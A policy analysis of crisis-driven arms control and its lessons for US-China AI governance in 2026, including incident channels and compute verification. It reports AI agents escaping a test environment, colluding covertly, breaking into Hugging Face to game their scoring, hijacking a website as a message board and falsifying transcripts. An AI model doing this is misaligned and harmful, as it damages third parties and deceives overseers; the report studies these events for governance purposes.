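| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Yes | Shared | Yes | Yes | Medium |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No | Shared | Yes | No | High on paper |
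| SALT I, 1972 | No | Shared | Partly | Yes | Medium |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, after 1974 | Yes | Shared | Partly | Partly | Low |
| Vienna Convention on ozone, 1985 | No | Shared | Yes | Not needed | Low |
| Chernobyl conventions, 1986 | Yes | Shared | Yes | Yes | Low |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Partly | Shared | Partly | Yes | High |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | No | Shared | Yes | Yes | High |
| Nunn-Lugar, 1991 | Yes | Shared | Partly | Partly | High |
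| Convention on Nuclear Safety, 1994 | Yes | Shared | Partly | Partly | Low |
| Additional Protocol, 1997 | Yes | Shared | No | Yes | High, but voluntary |
| Biological weapons protocol, 2001 | Yes | One-sided | Yes | Disputed | No agreement |
| Resolution 1540, 2004 | Yes | Shared | Partly | Partly | Low |
| Financial reforms after 2008 | Yes | Shared | Partly | Yes | Medium |
| Nuclear Security Summits, from 2010 | No | Shared | No | Partly | Low |
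| Syria's chemical weapons, 2013 | Yes | One-sided | Yes | Partly | High, under threat |
| Vienna Declaration, 2015 | Yes | Mostly one-sided | Yes | Partly | Low |
| Kigali Amendment, 2016 | No | Shared | Yes | Yes | High |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Yes | Shared | No | No | No new agreement |
| Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | Yes | Shared, but unequal | Partly | Disputed | Low; not in force |

The table leaves out quiet periods that produced nothing, so it doesn't show that crises are bad for cooperation. Excluding the Montreal Protocol, which is hard to classify, 3 of the 15 cases with a crisis led to an agreement of high depth, compared with 4 of the 7 without one. Adding just three failures discussed earlier (the talks on aircraft and armies between the world wars, the missile freeze proposed in 1964, and the treaty to end production of fissile material) changes 4 of 7 to 4 of 10.

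The link between monitoring and depth looks stronger. Seven of the eight agreements rated high had monitoring that was at least partly feasible, as Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts. The exception is the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union violated. But even if the eight were a random sample, one exception would be compatible with a true share of exceptions anywhere from under 1 percent to about 53 percent. They were not a random sample, and it is easier to call monitoring feasible when one already knows that a treaty worked.

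A small, hand-picked set of cases is better for disproving general rules, which takes only one clear counterexample, than for measuring how often something happens. Kigali shows that governments can accept deep cuts without a fresh disaster, and COVID-19 shows that harm to everyone doesn't guarantee a working treaty. Individual histories can also explain why governments acted as they did better than a count of cases could. For example, the American objections of July 2001 came before the anthrax letters and outlasted them, which helps explain why that crisis changed so little.

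## The United States, China and AI incidents in 2026

Rival governments sometimes agree to talk before anything has gone badly wrong. When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, as China's foreign ministry confirmed (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). In July, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) run by the American company OpenAI broke into another company's computers. By the end of September, the United States and China had agreed on a channel for warning each other of AI incidents.

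The break-in came too late to explain the dialogue, although the sequence resembles earlier cases in which an agreement followed a crisis. The break-in may still have influenced what the two governments chose to discuss.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In mid-July it announced that an AI agent had got into its systems, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with some of the usual safeguards turned off, and the models had escaped from the test environment.

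The public learned the scale of the attack five weeks later from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from another organisation spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, which began on 11 July and died down the next day. Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could fool it.

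These figures are estimates. The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI tools they describe as often unreliable. METR also depends on good relations with AI companies and admits that this affected some of its editing decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

The agents took test solutions from Hugging Face's database and entered four accounts at four other online services. The break-in was closest to a near miss. It did little damage compared with Chernobyl or the anthrax letters, but it showed that a large group of agents could cooperate on an attack nobody had asked for.

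### Did the incident lead to the channel?

On the day OpenAI made its disclosure, Reuters reported that the United States and China were already planning to hold AI talks in September (reprinted by AsiaOne as *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say*, 2026). Hugging Face had announced the intrusion only a few days earlier, so its announcement is unlikely to have prompted the plan.

The talks seem to have grown out of fear of a new capability. The American company Anthropic had built Mythos, a model unusually good at hacking, and had not released it to the general public. Analysts told Reuters that Mythos was among Beijing's priorities for the talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who later led the American side, said in May that the aim was to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors". The ozone convention of 1985 also began with governments responding to a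 danger that had not yet done visible harm.

The incident is more likely to have influenced the agenda. American aims became more specific between May and September, and several new subjects appeared after OpenAI's disclosure.

| Subject | In public reports by |
|---|---|
| Keeping powerful models from non-state groups | May |
| Control over the release of advanced models such as Mythos | 21 July |
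| Chinese copying of American models | 21 July |
| Information-sharing between laboratories to prevent AI cyberattacks | 5 September |
| Misuse of AI agents | September |
| Government alerts about serious incidents | 20 September |

Reuters wrote on 5 September that the agent incidents added urgency to the talks, in a report The Jerusalem Post reprinted as *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*. The report mentioned the Hugging Face attack and an earlier case in which OpenAI agents took over a German website and used it as a message board. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in September, "It is now or never." In July he had told Reuters that a first meeting was unlikely to solve any major problems.

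This evidence is suggestive, but no official has publicly credited the incident with producing the channel. Triolo spoke as an outsider, and Reuters did not attribute its remark about urgency to anyone in government. An agenda also tends to fill up as a meeting approaches, with or without an incident. Both governments had worried about AI-driven cyberattacks before July. A warning line is also one of the easiest things for rivals to agree on, as Washington and Moscow showed in 1963.

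Even if the incident made a channel more likely, the talks might have produced one without it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the talks had a 50 percent chance of producing a channel without the incident and a 70 percent chance with it. Out of 100 such cases with an incident, 70 would end in a channel, but 50 of those would have had one anyway. The incident would have made the difference in only 20 of the 70, or 29 percent.

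The break-in probably helped put agents and alerts on the agenda, but there is much less sign that it made either government willing to give anything up. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

### What the governments agreed in September

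Bessent made the American proposal on 20 September, at talks in Manhattan that also covered trade. Under the proposal, each government would notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bessent presented this as a communication channel rather than anything like a treaty. China's trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, called the talks "not bad", but Chinese officials did not say whether they accepted the proposal.

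Six days later, after Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced that they would set up a channel and hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits. The White House said the dialogue's next exchange would take place by November. The Trump administration uses "superintelligence" for AI in general, while AI researchers usually use it for systems far more capable than people. The White House said that Xi had agreed to use the term too.

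The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that this emphasis on working-level contacts suggested the two sides were trying to make stable relations less dependent on their leaders. That is a reasonable case for a modest agreement, since officials who already know each other can respond faster in an emergency.

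The public statements leave out most of what an alert system needs. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House did not define "incident". Neither government has publicly named the officials who would send and receive alerts, or said what a government must do after receiving one. They have not announced a way to check whether an alert is accurate or whether a government has kept quiet about an incident. The notification convention adopted after Chernobyl at least obliges states to report certain accidents.

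Some of these details may exist in private. A vague agreement can also be a sensible start, because agreeing on a definition first might have taken years. But without a definition, either government can stay silent and deny that it has broken any promise.

### How the channel would have handled the break-in

It is unclear whether the Hugging Face attack would have qualified for an alert. Under Bessent's proposal, it would have qualified only if the American government treated it as a national security event. The agents belonged to one private company and attacked another, and neither company was Chinese. If such cases don't count, the two governments would not have used the channel to warn each other about the best-known AI incident of the year.

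An early alert would also have contained very little information. OpenAI made its disclosure ten days after the attack began, and METR published its count of the agents 46 days after the attack began. A government can't warn anyone until a company tells it what has happened, and Washington and Beijing have not announced any requirement that companies report incidents for use in the channel.

The channel could be most useful if American AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese company, or the reverse. Beijing would want to know at once whether the US government had ordered the attack. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and a quick explanation might do that.

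However, a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. To be believed, Washington might have to share records of what the agents had done, which could reveal the abilities of an unreleased American model. Monitoring involves the same trade-off. OpenAI made even its invited investigators leave some details out of their published report to protect its intellectual property. Sharing the records may not settle the matter, because METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated.

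### The meeting in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In his speech beforehand, Bessent said the meeting would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology.

The result Bessent reported afterwards was an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it in slightly different ways. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should be launched without human involvement.

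A rule requiring human involvement in every decision would bar an air defence system from firing at incoming missiles by itself. A rule covering only the launch of a major operation would let a commander approve an attack and then leave AI-guided drones to choose the targets.

In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers far more military activity but is much vaguer. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it will work. It would be very hard to verify, because an outside observer can't see whether a person or a program made a decision inside another country's command system, and few armed forces would let a rival inspect theirs.

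The main public account of the agreement also comes from Bessent. In Shenzhen, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, which is consistent with Bessent's account but too general to confirm a specific promise about military operations.

It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place as a separate meeting. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced one or published any results. Officials may have counted the Shenzhen discussion as the exchange. If so, its known result is the understanding on military decisions, and there is no public sign that the two sides shared the testing methods Bessent had mentioned.

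### What each side wants

Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety. Trump had made a similar argument before the September summit, saying that regulating AI could let China overtake the United States.

Soon after the dialogue was announced, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". The United States had already urged the G20 governments to take a hands-off approach to regulating AI. An incident channel is compatible with these positions because it doesn't restrict what any company may build.

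Xi's position sounds more favourable to deeper cooperation, but it is hard to test. China's statement after the September summit was a page long and gave few details. China also has less computing power than the United States, so it may gain from rules that slow the United States down.

In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development for safety reasons. He wrote that this would require cooperation with China, but that the United States should keep restricting sales of advanced chips there. China's foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). From Beijing's point of view, Amodei was asking China to cooperate on safety while accepting a permanent disadvantage.

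Each government also suspects the other's motives. American officials accuse Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. China says the United States is trying to suppress Chinese companies to build a monopoly. Samm Sacks, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, argued before the September summit that the leaders did not need a formal agreement, and that they could make later cooperation easier simply by acknowledging that AI threatens both countries, a modest standard that the dialogue has met.

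### The chip controls

Companies need large numbers of advanced chips to train and run the strongest AI models, and the United States has limited sales of the best ones to China for years. At the talks in September, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were not up for discussion. Stanciuc describes these controls as the subject Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen.

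Leaving chips out made it easier to agree on the channel, since the two governments didn't have to settle their most important dispute first. It also gave China nothing on the issue it cared about most, so China had less reason to make concessions.

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts thought the new curbs could strain the improving relations. Xi still met Trump that week and, by Bessent's account, they agreed on military AI.

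This could mean that the two governments have separated safety from competition, as Washington and Moscow did when they kept their hotline running through later quarrels, or that the AI agreements have so far required so little that neither side would gain by abandoning them. A demand for inspections or limits on training would be a better test, but neither government has publicly made one.

### The United Nations processes

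The United Nations has two newer bodies that include far more countries. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise research on AI's risks and benefits every year without prescribing policy. It also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting for governments and other groups. The General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 over American objections. It scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

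Neither body can require a state to report an incident or admit investigators. Both deal only with non-military AI, so the understanding that Bessent described falls outside their work. The panel could still help supply the missing definition of an incident, because countries that distrust each other may accept wording more easily from a group of experts than from a rival.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Tariffs are likely to take up much of that meeting, since the two governments have not settled planned tariff cuts or the future of their trade truce.

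## What carries over from nuclear and other cases to AI

Nuclear controls depend on fissile material, which is scarce, physical and hard to make. Advanced AI has one somewhat similar ingredient, the specialised chips for training and running models. But a trained model is a set of numbers called weights, stored in files, and anyone who gets hold of the files can copy them.

### Chips, weights and fissile material

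| | Fissile material | AI chips | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scarcity** | Few plants can make it | Few companies can make them | None once copies spread |
| **Visibility** | Radioactive; production plants are large | Large clusters are visible, single chips are not | Files on a drive |
| **Copying** | Impossible | Requires an advanced factory | Quick and almost free |
| **Ownership** | Mostly governments | Mostly companies | Mostly companies |
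| **Civilian value** | Mainly power and research | High | Very high, across the economy |
| **Speed of change** | A bomb needs about as much as ever | New generations every year or two | New models every few months |

The supply of AI chips is highly concentrated. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC makes them, and only ASML builds the machines TSMC needs, according to *Summary* (2026) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international ban on superintelligence. But once chips leave the factory, they are harder to find than uranium because they emit no radiation.

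A model's weights have no close nuclear equivalent. Vermeer notes that when nuclear secrets leaked, the loss was irreversible, but a state that stole a bomb design still had to produce the fissile material. Someone who steals a model's weights doesn't have to train the model, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it. The owner also keeps the original and may not notice the theft.

A dangerous amount of computing power is also much harder to define than a dangerous amount of plutonium. The IAEA's figure for plutonium is 8 kg, twice the US Department of Energy's figure of 4 kg. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews treaty proposals that regulate models above a certain amount of training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of arithmetic a chip performs. The proposed thresholds run from 10²¹ to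 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of 10,000. They also have to change as training methods improve, and two researchers cited in the review suggest revising them every couple of months.

Analysts disagree about whether the leading states fear the same harm. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) argues that the major powers are beginning to agree about the most catastrophic dangers. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025), a Chinese-hosted report, partly supports this. It calls for a UN-centred framework to prevent major global risks, but also criticises export controls for reflecting a zero-sum mindset.

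Governments can all fear losing control of AI and still fear coming second more. The column *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) describes a meeting in Beijing where its author mentioned that Washington and Moscow took more than ten years after 1962 to start cooperating on nuclear risks. His Chinese counterpart replied that things had turned out badly for the Soviet Union.

### Counting clusters and inspecting their use

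A cluster that trains the strongest models has thousands of chips and needs a lot of power and cooling, so outsiders can usually find it, but they can't see what it is computing. Daley points out that the same cluster may run commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

To check that a training run stayed below an agreed limit, inspectors might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. From this, the inspectors would also learn how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power, which sites do national security work, and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process.

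In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, the building is easy to distinguish, but it is hard to distinguish how it is being used. Integration is also high, because much of the economy and the armed forces can use the same hardware. This combination puts computing clusters in the "dead zone", where states have reached almost no agreements. Long-range missiles became easier to limit once armed forces kept them apart from space rockets. Governments could similarly keep military and civilian AI on separate clusters, but that would be expensive, and an outsider would still have to confirm the separation.

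Another approach is to have the chips produce a cryptographic record that a run stayed within the limit, without revealing anything else. This would serve the same purpose as the X-ray sensor that helped rescue the INF Treaty. Daley calls the property this approach needs "filterability", meaning that the inspected state can check what the other side collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that the method would work against a hostile state.

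An analyst can uncover secrets by combining even narrow records. A series of records may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival can store them until it has better AI to analyse them. Daley expects a loop in which a state that fears spying shares less, the other side becomes less certain and asks for more access, and the first state's fear grows. More capable monitoring can therefore make a deal harder to reach.

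Others are more hopeful. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that limits on developing the strongest models could be verified and independently audited. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes Baker's study of nuclear verification. Baker thinks AI verification is manageable if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods early. However, a domestic audit is much easier than one by a rival country, because the auditor isn't a potential enemy.

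Limits on chips would also leave gaps. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that AI would keep improving through better data and algorithms, so an agreement might have to restrict research as well. Such research should be easier to monitor because researchers need computing power to test their ideas and few people can currently do frontier work. Their small number will no longer help if AI takes over much of the research.

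### The criticism of nuclear analogies

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early control of new technologies, security strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Proposals for an AI version of the IAEA are especially common.

Critics of comparing AI to nuclear weapons object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, companies lead its development, it changes quickly and unpredictably, and people disagree about its risks. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to control the bomb in 1946, so several of the works exaggerate when they contrast the disagreement about AI with a unified response to Hiroshima.

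Hatz accepts that the differences between nuclear technology and AI are large but thinks the comparison is still useful. It gives analysts concepts, such as deterrence, for describing how AI rivals might behave. It also provides warnings, such as the Baruch Plan, which suggests that a rival will reject a proposal that locks in one country's lead. The comparison also makes ambitious ideas easier to discuss, because serious people once proposed international ownership of nuclear plants.

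This defence makes it almost impossible for the analogy to fail, because a nuclear policy counts as a lesson whether or not it would work for AI. Hatz also left out works that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case, or that made no recommendations for AI, so the review may include too few people who found the comparison unhelpful. The Baruch Plan didn't work even though people took it seriously, so the fact that people once took a bold plan seriously is not evidence that it would work.

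The analogy between nuclear weapons and AI is most reliable for problems that don't depend on the physics of the bomb. For example, inspectors learn more than they came to check, whether they are visiting a missile factory or a data centre. The analogy is much less reliable as a guide to which institution to build.

### Which agreement fits which risk

AI is too varied for any one precedent to fit. Vermeer suggests that a nuclear-style system could suit AI that is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that inspectors can monitor. AI with minimal risks could follow the looser model of Internet governance.

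For AI that is dangerous but widely accessible, he uses genetic engineering as a precedent. In the 1970s biologists paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they had agreed on safety rules, and Soviet scientists joined the consensus. Agreement was easier because the group was small and the questions were technical. A later consensus against editing human embryos was weaker, and in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited babies. Far more people develop AI today than worked on those experiments in the 1970s, and more money is at stake.

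The US government used export controls to try to stop the spread of encryption software and failed. Vermeer warns that controls on openly published AI models could fail in the same way.

The table matches four AI risks with the arrangements described in earlier sections. The matches are judgements.

| AI risk | Closest precedent | What helps | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accident that spreads across borders | Hotline, Chernobyl notification convention | Cheap, with no inspections | A definition of an incident |
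| Use by terrorists or criminals | Resolution 1540, security upgrades | No government wants these groups armed | Control over published weights |
| A military system that escalates a conflict | Hotline, limits on particular weapons | Both sides fear accidental war | A way to check command systems |
| Loss of control over a much stronger model | INF Treaty | Training needs large clusters | Inspection that doesn't reveal secrets |

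A shared definition of an incident would be an easy first step. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) suggests that countries could agree on how serious an incident must be to require a report, and on what information to share with whom. The World Internet Conference reports that recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, but current incident databases rely on news articles, so some of that rise may reflect more press coverage.

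### Which safety work rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues also asked how risky it would be for rivals to work together on technical AI safety. They considered whether the work could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm. They judged that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification research and writing shared protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations.

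| Area | Attraction | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Verification research | Both sides are more likely to trust a method they built together | A hidden backdoor could let a rival fake compliance |
| Protocols | Mostly writes down what both sides already know | States may push standards that favour their own industries |
| Infrastructure | Pools the cost of tools and computing power | A rival could use it to build harmful systems |
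| Evaluations | Each side could use the other's test results | Methods that draw out a model's dangerous abilities may also improve it |

Developers could reduce the danger of backdoors by working in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. Each area also has exceptions. For example, testing the systems that supervise a model looks safer than testing the model itself.

The study rates risks but not benefits, so the easiest areas may not be the most useful. Its ratings are also the researchers' own judgements. Events in 2026 are so far consistent with the ranking, which places sharing methods for testing models among the harder areas. There is no public sign that the United States and China have shared such methods.

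Scientists may again find it easier to cooperate than governments do. Researchers from the United States and China work together more than those from any other two countries, and since 2017 China has been the most common foreign partner on American AI safety papers, though most of these papers have no foreign co-author. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) argues for "AI safety in parallel", which he calls modest and pragmatic but vital.

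### Paying for a rival's AI security

In an AI version of Nunn-Lugar, one state would help another protect its model weights and data centres from thieves. The United States has an interest in keeping a dangerous Chinese model away from criminals, just as it did with Soviet warheads.

In the early 1960s, before Nunn-Lugar, the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this was possible because early versions were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. Hatz cites Ding's finding that sharing more complex safety technology requires close cooperation and a high degree of trust. Protecting model weights is complex, so this small precedent may not help much.

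Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could develop common standards for protecting model weights, and ways for a third party to confirm that a company meets them. This would be less demanding than direct aid, and each company could keep its own defences secret, but the work could still reveal weaknesses in existing systems.

Direct aid would meet stronger objections. A Chinese laboratory would have to show its defences to people who might want to break in, and it might suspect that American equipment contained a backdoor. American critics would say that better protection helps a competitor and makes its models harder for US intelligence to watch. The aid would also not protect models whose developers publish the weights.

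The largest difference is money. Russia accepted foreigners at secret sites when it couldn't pay its own guards, and became less willing as it recovered. China can pay for its own security. MIRI cites the Moscow science centre as a precedent for its proposed limits on research, but that centre worked with scientists whose institutes had stopped paying them, and leading AI researchers have plenty of job offers. Aid might be more useful to poorer countries that host data centres but lack security specialists.

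### Whether to wait for a crisis

Some researchers want governments to limit AI before a disaster, while others think this is unrealistic and would rather prepare for the aftermath. In November 2025, MIRI published a detailed draft treaty for the first approach. It would start with the United States and China, and other countries would join later.

The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and any further training of an existing model that uses more than 10²³. Runs above 10²² would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. States would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into monitored facilities. A 16-chip cluster cost very roughly $500,000 in 2025 and is about the size of one at a well-funded university laboratory.

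The treaty would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence, and either country could demand inspections at short notice. As a last resort, states could attack a facility where people were trying to build superintelligence. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice.

If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 16 chips would take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴. A small unmonitored cluster would therefore pose little danger at first. But if better methods halve the computation needed for a given model every year, then after three years the same cluster could do in about seven months what used to take five years. The treaty lets its technical body lower the thresholds, but inspectors would then have many more sites to watch, which is a good argument for acting early.

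The treaty would require a large sacrifice. It would ban new training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and by 2025 developers had already trained about 30 models, starting with GPT-4, with more than ten times that much. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) believe the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they concede that the political will doesn't exist.

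MIRI replies that political will often seems absent until it suddenly appears, and that a near miss, public pressure or better understanding among policymakers could produce it. It also proposes moving in stages, from joint promises and communication channels to voluntary disclosure and then verified limits. The channel agreed in September 2026 resembles one of the early steps. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, adds that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. That is true, but a government may doubt the danger or believe it can build such AI safely.

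Some proposals are milder. Scholefield and colleagues want a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would audit the most powerful models and could pause their development. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI called on leading AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Companies can move faster than diplomats, but an agreement among them doesn't bind companies that refuse to join.

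Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the current US-China dialogue to aim for some constraints on both countries' AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects that this would treat a discussion about reducing risks as an arms control negotiation.

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht doubts that international institutions built before a crisis can succeed. He argues that the United States wants little from other countries on AI, that verification would expose the secrets of both leading powers, and that governments disagree about how important AI is. His best argument is that governments' views of AI will change several times while diplomats negotiate, and each change can undo earlier compromises. He gives the example of the European Union's AI Act, which began as technical market regulation and almost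 failed once AI became a major political issue.

Leicht expects narrow deals in response to particular shocks, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks or the spread of a dangerous system to rogue groups. The incident channel is a partial counterexample, because the two governments had planned their talks before the break-in at Hugging Face. But the channel requires very little of either side, so it doesn't refute his claim about meaningful agreements.

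Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House also expect rapid progress only after a crisis, and they give the most detailed advice on preparing for one. They propose that diplomats draft treaties in advance, agreeing on the main obligations and leaving separate modules to be adapted to the particular crisis. "Red lines" would define unacceptable risks, and crossing one would trigger an agreed response, such as a duty to report a threat. National AI safety institutes would get formal emergency powers and would need technical tools, such as procedures for shutting a model down. Experts and officials in different countries would build contacts before they needed them.

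The best argument for drafting agreements before a crisis is that leaders in a crisis have no time to start from nothing. Leicht agrees and wants simple proposals that leaders could adopt in parts at a late-night crisis meeting. The objection is that drafters can postpone the hardest questions without solving them. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest leaving enforcement and the sharing of burdens until later. The negotiators of the Pandemic Agreement similarly postponed the question of virus samples, and their treaty still isn't open for signature. Chatham House's example of a draft prepared before governments were ready to adopt it is the amendment on HFCs, which they adopted without a disaster.

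Preparing for a crisis doesn't rule out seeking limits now. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an early treaty has a 5 percent chance of success. Suppose also that the first major crisis has a 20 percent chance of being irreversible, and that otherwise it has a 30 percent chance of leading to an agreement. Waiting for the crisis then gives a 24 percent chance of an agreement in time (0.8 × 0.3). Trying both gives about 28 percent, provided that a failed early attempt doesn't spoil the later one. A failed attempt could do that by convincing China that safety proposals were a way to hold it back.

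### Which incidents would lead to agreement, and which to blame

If the earlier cases are a guide, an AI crisis is more likely to lead to cooperation when its cause is clear, the major powers suffer about equally and institutions that can respond already exist. Wilkinson and colleagues think crises are least productive when their origins are disputed, experts are politicised and there is somebody to blame.

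A market crash caused by AI trading programs in several countries at once would be among the crises most favourable to cooperation, because central banks would have records of the trades, every large economy would suffer, and the Financial Stability Board already exists. A failure in software used by two countries' power grids would also give them a common problem, but countries have fewer joint institutions for dealing with grid failures.

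A disease designed with AI would probably lead governments to blame each other. Investigators might never establish who made it or which model they used, and governments could argue about its origin as they did about the origin of COVID-19. An attack by a Chinese AI agent on American hospitals would be worse, even if it was an accident, because only one side would suffer and many Americans would assume that Beijing had ordered it. An autonomous weapon that killed another country's soldiers could start a conflict before anyone had examined the records.

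An escaped model that copied itself onto computers in both countries is harder to classify, because the danger would be shared but a company in one country would have built the model. That company's government would be under pressure to deny responsibility. A quick admission through the incident channel could determine whether the two governments cooperate.

Waiting for a crisis is reasonable only if governments can recover from the first one. A commentary published by RUSI, a London defence institute, points out that they have so far had that chance with nuclear weapons, partly through luck. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments not to wait for "another warning shot". The possibility that the first crisis will be irreversible is the strongest reason to act early, although nobody knows how likely that is.

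A dangerous AI model may be hard to contain because its weights can be copied. Daley notes that if monitors detect a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the finished model, the information comes too late to serve as a warning. Engineers could build a shelter over the damaged reactor at Chernobyl, but if a dangerous model escaped, governments might never find all the copies, even if they agreed to stop training new models.
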